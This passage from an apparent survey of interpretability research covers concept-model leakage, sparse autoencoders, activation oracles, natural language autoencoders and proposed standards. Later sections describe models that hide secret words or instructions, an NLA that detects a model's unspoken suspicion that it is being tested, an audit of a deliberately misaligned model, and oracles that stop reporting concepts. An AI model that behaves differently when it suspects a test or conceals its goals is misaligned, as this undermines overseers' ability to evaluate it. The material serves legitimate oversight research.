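If a user counts values above 0.5 as "present", the leaky model detects concept 1 perfectly. But the difference between 0.1 and 0.4 also reveals concept 2. The rest of the model can get every answer right from this one value by treating anything above 0.25 as a "yes".

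Parisini and colleagues measure leakage with mutual information, written I, which is the amount that one quantity reveals about another. For a concept C, the model's value Ĉ and the answer Y, there is leakage if

I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y)

If the four cases in the table are equally common, knowing whether concept 1 is present provides 0.31 bits of information about the answer. The leaky value provides 0.81 bits, enough to determine the answer, so the leakage is the difference, 0.5 bits. Parisini and colleagues use a similar comparison to detect leakage from one concept to another.

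When networks were trained on this task with very little weight on concept accuracy, their values for concept 1 followed the right answer more closely than they followed concept 1 itself. Leakage was impossible in a model whose two parts were trained separately and whose concepts could only be 0 or 1.

The danger is greatest when someone changes a concept's value. Suppose a model recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy, using concepts such as how aggressive the tumour looks. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which is not one of the model's concepts. Training may lead the model to store clues about the spread in the value for aggressiveness. A doctor who corrected that value would unknowingly erase the clues, and the recommendation could change for a reason unrelated to aggressiveness.

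### Is some leakage necessary?

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that researchers should control leakage instead of trying to eliminate it. Concept lists are nearly always incomplete because labels are expensive and nobody knows in advance which concepts a task will need. A model that must recognise reptiles without the concept "scales" will do badly unless it can get the missing information some other way.

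Espinosa Zarlenga compared two models that identified bird species with only 22 concepts. One had no leakage, while the other had 500 additional neurons with no assigned meaning. The model without leakage identified 47.6% of the birds, and the model with leakage identified 73.3%. They detected the 22 concepts almost equally well and used them similarly. On average, the models shared 4.3 of the five neurons with the largest weights for each species, about as many as two models without leakage that differed only in their random starting point.

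The leaky model worked this well only when trained with an extra penalty for errors in the answer after the true values replace all the predicted concepts. Without the penalty, correcting the concepts in some leaky models hardly improved their answers.

Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if the model keeps the information about the answer that the listed concepts miss, and if the information about each listed concept is in the part that a user changes when correcting that concept. The explanation will still be incomplete, but a model without leakage would explain no more and make many more mistakes.

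This is a convincing case against banning leakage, but it doesn't show that leaky models are equally easy to understand. Comparing the five largest weights ignores the combined effect of hundreds of small ones, and the extra 26 percentage points of accuracy must come from information outside the 22 concepts. A user should at least see how much of each answer comes from unnamed neurons. The language model Steerling-8B makes this possible by separating the concepts' contributions from the remainder.

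A few months later, *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) tested this defence. Espinosa Zarlenga worked on the paper, as did Christopher Banerji, a co-author of the study with the two-concept task. The paper proves that correcting a concept can make the answer much worse even if the condition on each concept's information holds exactly and the other condition holds almost exactly.

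The arthritis model from the previous section can show how this might happen. It calculates a grade as 0.2 + 0.8 × (narrowed joint) + 1.0 × (bone spur). Suppose it also has an unnamed neuron, and it grades a knee with a narrowed joint and no bone spur:

| | Narrowed joint | Bone spur | Unnamed neuron | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct grading | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Model's prediction | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
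| After the doctor's correction | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 1.8 |

When a model fails to register a narrowed joint in the concept meant to represent it, an unnamed neuron can compensate for the error. If a doctor then corrects the concept, the model counts the narrowing twice.

Espinosa Zarlenga's training penalty applies only when someone corrects every concept, whereas a busy doctor would probably correct a few. Verghese and colleagues therefore examined the effect of partial corrections. They trained models on bird photographs with 80 lists of 50 concepts, and corrected the concepts one by one in 512 random orders. With the penalty, correcting all 50 concepts slightly reduced the average error, but in 91.2% of the sequences, the error was at some point higher than before any corrections. The problem was worse for lists that left out more of the relevant information.

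They then added a second penalty for any single correction that increases the error:

max(0, error after the correction − error before it)

This reduced the share of sequences with a harmful stage to 51.4%, while accuracy stayed at about 78%. The new penalty also cut the average rise in error from its starting point to the worst stage, from 0.0054 to 0.0004. These are averages over many photographs, so a correction could still do serious harm in an individual case. Verghese and colleagues also corrected the concepts in random order, and a doctor who starts with the most suspicious concept might get better or worse results.

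### Explanations that depend on the example data

Someone has to supply the concepts and the pictures that illustrate them. To see how much this matters, Ramaswamy and colleagues explained one scene-recognition network with two collections of labelled photographs, ADE20k and Pascal. A simple method that fits the network's predictions to the labelled concepts gave quite different explanations:

| Scene | Top concepts with ADE20k | Top concepts with Pascal |
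|---|---|---|
| Hockey arena | Grandstand, goal, ice rink, scoreboard | Plaything, road |
| Cornfield | Field, plant, sky, streetlight | Tire, sky, dog, water, signboard |

The other methods had the same problem. One method labels individual neurons, and its labels for 60 of 123 neurons differed greatly between ADE20k and Pascal. It labeled one neuron "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal. For TCAV, the two collections gave directions for the same concept that were nearly at right angles on average, though each direction detected its concept well in its own collection. Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that the cause is differences between the collections, such as dogs appearing in 12% of the Pascal photographs but only 0.5% of those in ADE20k. They recommend using examples that resemble the network's training data.

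They also questioned whether a network could be using the concepts. Explaining "bathroom" in terms of "bathtub" suggests the network recognises the bathtub first, but "bathtub" and the four other main concepts in one explanation were all harder to learn than "bathroom". On a scale where 100% is perfect, the median score was 7.6% for concepts and 37.5% for scenes. For birds, it was 2.3% for concepts and 65.9% for species.

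This is a good reason to doubt explanations that rely on concepts a network can barely detect. However, the comparison favours the scenes, because the network was trained to recognise them, while the concepts were detected only by a simple classifier applied to another network's activations. A network could also use a cue for bathtubs that is too rough to detect them reliably.

A later study, *ConceptSMILE* (Mollapour, Dehghani and colleagues, 2026), found that the method of extracting concepts matters too. It compared two ways of extracting concepts such as blood vessels and lesions from photographs of the retina. One used a program that outlines parts of medical images, and the other used a model that handles both images and text. The study altered regions of each photograph and measured how the concept scores changed. The outlining program located the concepts better, but the image-and-text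 model's scores for vessels were more faithful by the study's measure, and its results were more stable under some kinds of image flaws. A researcher could therefore make either method look better by reporting only one test.

Defenders of human concepts can reply that other explanations depend on such choices too. A heat map changes with its starting picture, and a circuit changes with the partner sentences used to find it. In each case, researchers can address the problem by reporting their choice and repeating the analysis with a reasonable alternative. If "dog" matters for cornfields in only one collection of images, it probably shouldn't appear in the explanation.

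### Problems that nobody thought to name

If a concept is missing from the list being tested, better example data can't reveal it. Someone using TCAV to explain a network that recognises fish might test "fins" and "scales" and get sensible scores for both. Those scores wouldn't show that the network also relied on the anglers' fingers in the photos.

The same problem affects AI safety. Pierucci and colleagues point out that developers monitor models for things people can specify, such as deception or power seeking, and these may cover only part of what influences a model's behaviour. Researchers keep finding familiar concepts, but this is weak evidence that models contain little else, since most methods start from a human label and look for a match. This is the main argument for bottom-up methods such as sparse autoencoders (SAEs).

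The usual reply is that bottom-up findings need human labels too. People usually judge an SAE by whether they can name its features, so a feature with no obvious name may look like a failure of the method even if it is important in the model's computation. Names may also mislead, as the title of *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) suggests. That paper argues that researchers should show that a feature is active at the right times and that it plays the same role in the model's computation as the concept it is named after.

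*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) makes a related criticism of Network Dissection, which labels a network's units from a fixed list of concepts. The method can't find concepts outside that list, and a unit that matches a listed concept isn't necessarily interpretable to people.

This reply only partly succeeds, because people can notice that a feature matters without naming it. Pierucci and colleagues distinguish identifying a representation from interpreting it. If turning down an unnamed feature reversed hundreds of loan decisions, an auditor would have reason to investigate it. An auditor working from a fixed list might never have looked. However, the auditor would have found the feature by checking loan decisions, which someone had already identified as important, so bottom-up methods reduce the dependence on human categories without removing it.

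Low-level descriptions of a model can't replace higher-level explanations. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim argue that even a complete map of a model's features and circuits would not be enough. They compare it to the full map of the nervous system of *C. elegans*, a tiny worm, which hasn't given scientists a meaningful understanding of the animal. Their argument covers only what a map can provide by itself, and researchers can run far more experiments on a network than on a worm. Still, someone would have to summarise the map before people could use it.

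The most defensible position is therefore to use both levels and test the connection between them. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that researchers who build concept models and those who study SAEs share the goal of confining each concept to a known part of the model. In the AlphaZero preprint, Schut and colleagues ran a simple test of such a connection. They found directions for known chess themes, then shifted AlphaZero's activations along them while it solved puzzles on those themes. With these shifts, it solved more of the puzzles, and the directions that detected their theme most accurately helped most.

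A connection that sounds reasonable can also do badly when researchers test it, as the carry variable did in the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark.

For the fish network, an SAE might find a feature that is active for many pictures of fish, and a researcher might call it "fingers". If the name is right, the feature should respond to hands in pictures without fish, and painting out the anglers' hands should lower the fish score. If turning the feature down in the original pictures has a similar effect, the name is probably good. If the feature responds to anything pink, the researcher should change the name and run the tests again.

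## Can plain-language descriptions of a model's internals be tested?

The label "fingers" for a feature is testable because it predicts when the feature will be active and what will happen when someone reduces its activation. Newer methods generate whole sentences about a model's activations, so researchers don't have to choose a list of concepts first. A sentence such as "the model suspects that this is a test" is harder to check, because nobody can observe what a model suspects.

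### Labels for single features

Researchers usually label an SAE's features by having a language model summarise the passages that activate each one most. To score a label, they give a language model the label and some new passages, and have it predict which passages activate the feature.

Suppose a feature is active in 10 of 20 test passages, six about zebras and four about horses. Its strongest activations are all on zebra passages, so it is labeled "zebras". A reader who uses only this label to predict where the feature is active would be right about the six zebra passages and the ten inactive ones, or 80%. The label "horse-like animals" would score 100%. But if the test had included only the passages with the strongest activations and unrelated text, "zebras" would also have scored 100%, and the test would not have shown that the label was too narrow.

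Even a description with a perfect score only identifies when a feature is active, not how the feature affects the model's output. Features of untrained networks can also score well.

The true description of a real feature is unknown, so FIND, a benchmark that Schwettmann and colleagues published in 2023, uses functions that researchers wrote. The describer chooses inputs, sees the outputs and describes the function. Language models often got the general behaviour right but missed local exceptions. For example, a model might write "adds 3" for a function that does something else for numbers between 10 and 20. FIND tests whether a describer can investigate an unknown function, but its functions are not circuits from a network.

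### Agents that explain circuits

*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (June 2026) applies the same idea to 84 of the small networks in InterpBench. One of these networks calculates the fraction of letters so far that are x. An MLP block marks each x, and an attention head averages the marks. An AI agent is given the circuit and some example inputs and outputs. It must assign each part one of five roles, describe what the part does, and work out the whole circuit's task.

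The agent examines a part's activations, proposes an explanation and writes code for an intervention to test it. If the test refutes the explanation, the agent tries another. The results for four language models were:

| Model | Correct roles | Quality of descriptions (0–1) | Correct tasks | Code that ran without errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 0.46 | 63% | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 0.58 | 75% | 93% |
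| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0.59 | 83% | 80% |
| Qwen-3-Coder-30B | 67% | 0.25 | 25% | 62% |

The roles are the easiest to get right. An agent that always chose the most common role would be right 44% of the time, and Qwen got two thirds of the roles right even though it described the parts badly. The stronger models usually proposed explanations that fitted their observations and went wrong later, with incomplete tests or faulty code.

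The benchmark omits InterpBench's two indirect-object circuits because a model might remember the published explanation instead of working it out. Memory could also have affected the study's one test on an ordinary model, where Claude correctly explained 8 of the 10 parts of a published circuit for adding three numbers.

### Activation oracles

To build activation oracles, which answer questions about another model's activations, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, started from copies of the models they wanted to study. The oracle's prompt contains a few placeholders followed by a question, such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" At each placeholder, they add an activation v from the studied model to the oracle's own activation h:

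h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

The formula first rescales v to the same length as h. If h has length 5 and v has length 20, v shrinks to a quarter of its length.

The training data had about a million examples of three kinds. Some asked about instructions the studied model had received, such as to talk like a pirate. Others were yes-or-no questions about a text. The largest group, about 600,000 examples, asked the oracle to predict up to 20 tokens just before or after the activations. Researchers know the right answer to each example because it comes from the text.

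The tests were quite different. Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracle on 20 versions of the language model Gemma that other researchers had trained to play Taboo, in which the model gives hints about a secret word but never states it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. On another task, finding an instruction that a model was hiding, it scored 59% against 52%. It matched or beat every other method on three of the four main tasks, including those that rely only on conversation with the model.

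However, the oracles often guess when they have little information. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, suggest asking the same question ten times and keeping an answer only if at least eight of the replies agree. On the Taboo task, this raised accuracy from 46.6% to 94.3% but kept answers for only 19.4% of cases.

Checking for agreement won't catch a mistake that is made consistently. In *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026) asked an oracle to predict the answers to arithmetic problems before the model had written them. It kept returning "10" and "12", even when the right answer was −8,369. They also found that 49.4% of the oracle's answers to a varied set of questions were vague or generic, which makes them hard to refute.

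Bauer and colleagues blamed some of the oracles' failures on bad questions in the training data. They wrote new questions about what a model would go on to write, choosing ones that were hard to answer from the text so far. Along with other changes, this raised the oracles' score on their benchmark from 0.244 to 0.435, where 0 is chance. The oracles became more specific and invented fewer details, but they still invent details frequently, according to Bauer and colleagues.

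An oracle can also miss something that is present. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) studies oracles that stop reporting a concept after further training. According to a summary, a failing oracle was usually confident in its wrong answer, even though an ordinary oracle could still recover the concept and a linear classifier could still find it inside the failing oracle. An auditor shouldn't treat an oracle's failure to mention something as evidence of its absence.

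### Natural language autoencoders

Unlike oracles, natural language autoencoders (NLAs) do not need training questions with known answers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic introduced NLAs in May 2026. An NLA consists of two language models, both made from copies of the model under study. The verbalizer turns an activation into a few short paragraphs, and the reconstructor tries to rebuild the activation from that text alone.

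Training has two stages. First, both models learn from summaries of texts that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote while imagining what a language model would be thinking about at that point. Then reinforcement learning rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that help the reconstructor, while the reconstructor learns to rebuild activations more accurately. The measure of success is

fraction of variance explained = 1 − (reconstruction error) / (error from always guessing the average activation)

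If those errors were 3 and 10, the fraction would be 0.7. The first stage typically reached 0.3 to 0.4, and the full training reached 0.6 to 0.8.

In one investigation, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English prompt in Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model represented the user as a native Russian speaker well before it began its answer. This led researchers to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the answers. Researchers using an oracle would have had difficulty thinking of the right question to ask it.

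A false description can still allow a good reconstruction. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that the text only has to identify the activation. If a verbalizer wrote "trout" for every text about zebras and "zebra" for every text about trout, the reconstructor could learn the swap during training and rebuild both activations perfectly, although every description would be false.

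Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for such private codes by paraphrasing the descriptions, reordering them and translating them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so it probably didn't depend on unusual wording. But the descriptions contained many false claims about the text. They were more reliable on general themes than on details, and true claims were more likely than false ones to recur at neighbouring words.

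*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) tested individual claims in descriptions from a publicly released NLA by changing one claim at a time to a false alternative and checking whether the reconstruction got worse. The reconstruction got worse for only about 2% of 1,517 specific claims. This figure is a lower bound, because a similar test detected a topic known to be in the activations only 28% of the time. Correcting for this by dividing 2% by 0.28 gives only about 7%, although the test may not be equally sensitive to topics and details. The reconstruction seems to depend mainly on the description's gist.

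Private codes did appear in Dingeto's small artificial networks, where the true content of every activation was known. A false phrase could be essential for the reconstructor trained with the verbalizer but much less important for one trained independently. Swapping in an independent reconstructor is therefore a good way to detect a private code.

In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) found that descriptions can lose useful information even as reconstruction improves. During the first 100 training steps, descriptions became better at revealing unwritten steps in mathematics problems and the period of a book. They then got worse at both, while reconstruction kept improving. Bazzani and Mossing also tried rewarding claims that another language model judged to be true. Doing this briefly at the end of training made the descriptions more accurate,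 but doing it for longer made them vague.

In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) changed the reconstruction target by modeling the whole range of activations that would fit a description. They report that this limits the growth of false claims during training.

### Do the descriptions change the model as expected?

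Interventions can test claims in a description that can't be checked against the text. When Opus 4.6 had to complete a rhyme, the NLA's description suggested that the model was planning to end the next line with "rabbit". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replaced the references to rabbits with references to mice, rebuilt an activation from each of the original and edited descriptions, and added the difference to the model's own activation. The model then ended the line with "mouse" or "house" instead, but only about half the time.

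The edit may only have made the word "mouse" more likely. A second experiment avoids this problem. The model had to name an odd number, but a note in its instructions showed that even numbers earned a reward. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description increased odd answers more than a random change to the activation did. The edit didn't mention odd answers, so the description had probably captured something the model used to choose a number.

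Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether NLAs can detect a model's unstated suspicion that it is being tested. In 10 of 16 evaluations, the share of transcripts whose descriptions mentioned a test was above 5%, and in seven of those 10 the model never mentioned one in writing. When the researchers rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to be more realistic, this rate fell or stayed the same in each. Shifting the model's activations towards or away from "this is a test" moved the rate in the expected direction. These results support using the rate to compare evaluations, but they don't show that a rate of 20% means the model is 20% sure it is being tested.

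### Did the description come from the activations?

The basic difficulty with all these methods is that the describer is itself a capable language model. Suppose a model reads "My name is Maria Silva", and an oracle reports that Maria's favourite food is pizza. The studied model may have learned this fact, in which case the oracle may have read it from the activations. But the oracle may have recovered only the name and guessed the rest, or even guessed from the question alone. Different controls rule out different possibilities:

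| Control | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Give a language model the text but no activations | The text was enough to answer the question |
| Ask the oracle without giving it any activations | The oracle already knew or guessed the answer |
| Teach the studied model facts the describer has never seen | The describer relies on its own knowledge |
| Run the same text through models with different secrets | The description ignores differences between the models |

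In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) applied the first control to an earlier kind of oracle, which answered questions about facts such as a country's currency. With activations from Llama 3, the oracle was right 64% of the time, as was an ordinary copy of Llama given only the text. With Ministral, the text-only copy scored 68% and the oracle 61%. The researchers also trained a model to rebuild the text from the activations, and answers based on the rebuilt text were about as good on most of the questions. A high score on this task is therefore not evidence that the oracle uses any information beyond the text.

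They then taught Llama about invented people. In one version, the facts fitted stereotypes about each person's name. In another, they shuffled the facts, and in a third even the foods and countries were made up. The oracle itself never saw these facts. Its accuracy was:

| Facts | Country | Favourite food | Favourite board game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fit the name | 72% | 19% | 42% |
| Shuffled | 3% | 3% | 1% |
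| Made up | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The oracle was evidently guessing from the names. In the reverse experiment, the oracle knew the made-up facts and the studied model didn't. The oracle still named the right food 45% of the time, and those correct answers could only have come from its own knowledge or from guessing among the few possible foods.

Karvonen and colleagues' later oracles did somewhat better on shuffled facts. In the open models, accuracy rose from about 5% without oracle training to about 14% with it. This suggests that the oracles read some information from the activations, but much less reliably than readers might assume from their fluent answers.

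Jakkli and colleagues tried to separate the text from the model's state. They gave a model problems that were either complete or missing a necessary number, then picked out phrases that appeared in its reasoning on both kinds of problem, such as "That means we only need to". In 53 of 54 cases, the oracle gave the same verdict for the complete and incomplete problems, and it never identified the missing information.

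They also ran the second control, on topics that Chinese models are trained to avoid. An oracle given no activations sometimes revealed more than an oracle given them. The training had apparently loosened the oracle's own censorship, so its answers were poor evidence about the studied model. The conference version of the study recommends both a test without activations and tasks that can't be solved from the nearby text.

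Bauer and colleagues reply that some of the failures come from the scoring. Karvonen and colleagues' original oracle often output "no" regardless of the question, so its accuracy at detecting when a model was flattering the user was only 50%. But it usually gave "yes" a higher probability when "yes" was correct, which resulted in an AUROC of 0.83. Accuracy did understate the oracle's performance, but scoring can't explain all the failures, since Jakkli and colleagues found an AUROC of only 0.60 on their own flattery test.

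The best evidence that a verbalizer reads activations comes from running the same text through different models. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applied the same verbalizer to three Taboo models given the same message and got three different answers. The difference can't come from the text or the verbalizer's own knowledge, because both stayed the same.

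A description can name the correct secret word by luck. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) therefore counts how often each secret word appears in descriptions of models with a different secret. Most words rarely appeared in these descriptions, but in one set of models "book" appeared in 40% of them. Without this control, the method would have seemed unusually good at finding "book".

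Anthropic's audit of a deliberately misaligned model leaves this question partly open. The model had learned about the flaws it exploited from invented documents. The verbalizer began as a copy of that model, so it had learned from the same documents and may have described the flaws from its own knowledge. This doesn't matter to an auditor who only wants to know what the model has learned. To show that the information came from a particular activation, researchers could give the same verbalizer activations from a version of the model that never saw the documents.

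Bazzani and Mossing tested whether the language model Qwen3-8B answered questions more accurately from an NLA's descriptions of its activations than from the text alone. The questions asked for a blogger's age group, a book's period and an essay writer's native language. With almost every wording, Qwen was more accurate when it used the descriptions. The descriptions therefore made available information that was missing from Qwen's direct answers. However, the verbalizer had much more training than the ordinary copy of Qwen, so a fairer comparison would also train a copy to describe the texts without seeing any activations. The advantage may also shrink in stronger models, since Claude Opus 4.8 answered much more accurately from the text than Qwen did.

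Researchers can also help keep a written explanation faithful to the model by basing it on evidence they can test separately. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, Sun (2026) uses highlights, the parts of an input that influenced a prediction, to guide the explanation. In fact-checking, one of Sun's examples, an explanation might link a claim to a sentence in the evidence used to check it. A researcher can then test the highlights and check whether the explanation describes them correctly, but the explanation can't be more faithful than the highlights. Sun evaluates whether explanations are faithful, plausible and helpful to users.

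Descriptions of activations have so far been least successful at predicting what a model would have done in other circumstances. Bazzani and Mossing used NLAs to judge whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer, and neither longer training nor their improvements to the method helped. They cite another 2026 study in which NLAs and several other methods predicted the effect of changing a prompt no better than a reader who had only the transcript. The activations may contain little information about what would have happened without the hint. If so, the better test is to remove the hint and rerun the model.

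## Should the field adopt common standards now, and in what form?

Interpretability researchers know many useful checks, such as repeating an analysis on a random network, but no widely enforced rule requires these checks. Official bodies have defined some of the field's terms, and several groups of researchers have proposed rules for papers.

### What have official bodies defined?

The most detailed official definitions are in TS 6254, a technical specification from the international standards organisations ISO/IEC (2025). It defines explainability as a property of an AI system that lets a given audience understand the reasons for the system's behaviour. ISO/IEC acknowledge that the field uses its terms inconsistently, and they don't distinguish explainability from what others call interpretability.

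Under the ISO/IEC specification, an explanation can express either a rationale or a justification. A rationale identifies causes that affected the decision. A justification only has to be sufficient for the decision, whether or not the system relied on it. Suppose a model refuses a loan because of the applicant's postcode, but the bank tells the applicant that their debt was too high. If that much debt would have been enough for a refusal, the bank's statement counts as an explanation under the specification, but most interpretability researchers would call it unfaithful. The specification also allows ease of understanding to take priority over faithfulness to the system's inner workings in explanations for end users.

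The definition closest to a test is "behavioural accuracy", which is how well the system's actual decisions match the outcomes that an explanation leads to. A researcher could give people an explanation, have them predict 100 loan decisions and count the matches. But the definition doesn't specify which 100 applications to use or how many matches are enough, and a high score wouldn't show that the explanation gives the model's real reasons. The specification also has about two pages on evaluating explanations. It is voluntary, and its stated scope is guidance on which methods suit which goals, so it is not a pass-or-fail test.

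The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) took a similar approach earlier. Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021), in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, proposed that an explainable system should:

- give evidence or reasons for its outputs
- make them understandable to the people who need them
- give reasons that correctly reflect how it produced the output
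- operate only under the conditions it was designed for, and only when it is confident enough

The second and third principles match the distinction between plausibility and faithfulness. For faithfulness, Phillips and colleagues list existing tests, such as deleting pixels and randomising weights, but don't prescribe one. They note that researchers were still developing ways to measure it, and they find too little work on the fourth principle to review. They compare AI systems with people, who often give false reasons for their decisions and will even defend choices they never made. A human explanation may therefore be a good baseline for clarity but a poor one for accuracy. The report is a non-binding roadmap for later work on measurement.

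*Article 13* of the European Union's AI Act will require high-risk systems to be "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output" and use it appropriately. A deployer is an organisation that uses the system, such as a bank. *Recital 72*, in the Act's preamble, adds that deployers should be able to understand how the system works. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, an amendment moved the start date for these duties to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for high-risk systems under Annex I.

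Article 13 has no test for what counts as "sufficiently transparent". According to the European Commission's *Article 13* page, the instructions for a system must include information such as its purpose, accuracy, risks and measures for human oversight. A bank could probably use all this information without learning anything about the model's activations.

The newest official guidance does not cover interpretability. In July 2026 NAAIMES, an international network that includes the AI institutes of the UK, the US, Japan and Singapore, completed *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). It explains how to score a model's outputs automatically, mainly to measure capabilities, but contains no method for finding out why the model produces them. Yet when the UK's AI Security Institute announced the guidance in *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*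 (2026), it wrote that trust in AI depends on "a shared understanding of why AI systems behave as they do".

Some of the advice from NAAIMES would still suit interpretability research. It recommends that evaluators define what they are measuring before they start, use separate data for tuning and for the final result, and check automated graders against human judgement on a representative sample. Researchers who use language models to grade the labels of sparse autoencoder features could adopt the last recommendation immediately.

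### Four proposals from researchers

The researchers' own proposals differ in how much work they would require and in who would make authors do it.

| Proposal | What authors would do | Who would enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Checklist (Moshkovitz and colleagues) | Define the goal, make claims refutable, test faithfulness, describe a real use and test the explanation in that setting | Reviewers who choose to apply it |
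| Disclosure rule (Lin and Liu) | List the assumptions behind any causal claim and test or stress at least one | Conferences, through their submission checklists |
| Continuous reviewing (Lan and colleagues) | Answer criticism and replications after publication | Other researchers, and later professional auditors |
| Five-dimension framework (Barez and colleagues) | Measure five qualities of an explanation and report all the results | Nobody so far |

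Moshkovitz and colleagues based their checklist on surveys of papers and practitioners. They argue that earlier papers have met each of its five items, though perhaps no single paper has met all five. The checklist is mainly for methods presented as useful to people. They also want reviewers to treat a well-defined problem or a well-designed evaluation as a real contribution. This could matter more than the checklist, because authors have little reason to spend months on an evaluation if reviewers only reward new methods.

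Lin and Liu proposed their rule after an audit found no paper with a dedicated section on its assumptions. They ask authors to do five things:

1. State in the abstract whether the paper makes a causal claim.
2. Name the strategy that supports the claim, such as activation patching.
3. List the assumptions in a numbered section, with the reasons for believing each one.
4. For each main assumption, test it, show how the results would change without it, or state what finding would count against it.
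5. Discuss what would remain of the conclusion if the main assumptions failed.

Lin and Liu apply this idea to "Interpretability in the Wild", the 2023 paper on the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2. "Interpretability in the Wild" would have had to state that the circuit contains every route the model uses for the task, that patching does not activate a parallel route, and that the difference between the two names' scores captures the behaviour. Reviewers could then have asked about parallel routes, which Makelov and colleagues later investigated. Lin and Liu borrowed the idea from economics, where disclosure has given critics definite assumptions to attack, though it hasn't ended disputes about causes.

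Lan and colleagues prefer to build a platform for criticism before writing rules. It would store results too small for a paper, such as failed replications and partial findings, which researchers now scatter across chat servers and social media. Users could comment at any time and would draft guidelines together, supporting each one with experiments. The system would also trace each claim to the evidence and other claims it depends on, so that if someone refuted an experiment, readers could see which later claims had relied on it.

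Lan and colleagues cite precedents from other fields. In biology, MIAME specifies the minimum that researchers must report about a microarray experiment, which measures the activity of many genes at once. In medicine, GRADE is a system for rating the quality and certainty of evidence. A list of things to report, like MIAME, could work for interpretability now, but a rating system like GRADE would need agreement that interpretability researchers don't yet have about which kinds of evidence are strong.

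The platform's main weakness is that it depends on volunteers. Lan and colleagues accept that it would be less useful if people didn't actively take part, and call for a community effort to encourage participation. Only four teams entered the 2025 contest based on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), even though it offered them a place on a leaderboard, and checking other people's work usually brings less credit than that.

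Barez and colleagues propose the most demanding standard. Their five dimensions are:

| Dimension | What researchers would measure |
|---|---|
| Attribution faithfulness | Whether a part's importance score matches the effect of intervening on it |
| Completeness | How much of the behaviour the explanation accounts for |
| Stability | Whether the result survives new random seeds, settings and wordings |
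| Causal validity | Whether the parts are necessary, sufficient and specific to the behaviour |
| Human interpretability | Whether people predict or repair the model better with the explanation |

They suggest formulas for each. The one for specificity would fill a gap in MIB, which doesn't penalise a method for returning parts that the model needs for everything:

specificity = |effect on the target behaviour| / sum of |effects| on the target and control behaviours

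Suppose removing a circuit for addition lowers accuracy by 40 percentage points on addition, 35 on naming capital cities and 25 on grammar. Its specificity, the drop on addition divided by the total drop across all tasks, is 40/100, or 0.4. A circuit that mattered equally for all three tasks would score 0.33, so this one is barely specific to addition. With nine control tasks instead of two, a circuit that mattered equally for every task would score 0.1, and a score of 0.4 would be four times that baseline. Scores from different papers would therefore be comparable only if the papers used the same control tasks.

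The formula for sufficiency divides the model's performance with only the circuit active by its normal performance. On a task with two possible answers, a circuit that retained none of the model's ability could still produce the right answer half the time by chance, and so score at least 0.5. Barez and colleagues also require a comparison with random, equally large sets of the model's parts, which would reveal this. They offer the framework as a starting point and accept that other formulas may be better, that any pass mark would be somewhat arbitrary, and that measuring all five dimensions could be too demanding for large studies.

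### An imagined paper under the checklist and the disclosure rule

Suppose a bank screens loan applications with a language model, and a team trains one SAE on the model's activations. The team finds a feature that is active when an application mentions bankruptcy or missed payments, and labels it "financial distress". Turning the feature down changes 80% of refusals to approvals. The team writes in its abstract that this feature is "responsible for" refusals and that the explanation "helps loan officers trust the model".

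| Problem with the paper | Checklist | Disclosure rule |
|---|---|---|
| "Responsible for" is vague | Catches it | Catches it |
| "Helps trust" is not a specific use | Catches it | Misses it |
| No loan officer has tried the explanation | Catches it | Misses it |
| A different SAE might split the feature in two | Misses it | Catches it |
| Turning the feature down might activate a pathway that is normally inactive | Misses it | Catches it |
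| The change might also affect unrelated answers | Misses it | Misses it |

The paper would do well on two items on the checklist. Its main claim is falsifiable, because turning the feature down might have changed nothing, and the intervention is a reasonable test of faithfulness. To pass the others, the team would have to define its terms, choose a specific use, such as finding wrongful refusals, and test whether loan officers find more of them when they have the explanation.

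The disclosure rule would require the team to state its assumption that "financial distress" is one of the model's own units. A larger SAE could test that assumption. If it had separate features for bankruptcy and missed payments, and only the bankruptcy feature changed the model's decisions, the team would have to narrow its conclusion to bankruptcy.

A revised paper could satisfy either set of rules and still fail the other. A feature that is really two features might still help loan officers find more wrongful refusals, while a carefully disclosed mechanism might be useless to them. The disclosure rule also lets authors meet the requirement for most assumptions by stating what would count against each one, without running the experiment. Only the framework by Barez and colleagues would require the team to check the effect on unrelated answers.

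### Is it too early?

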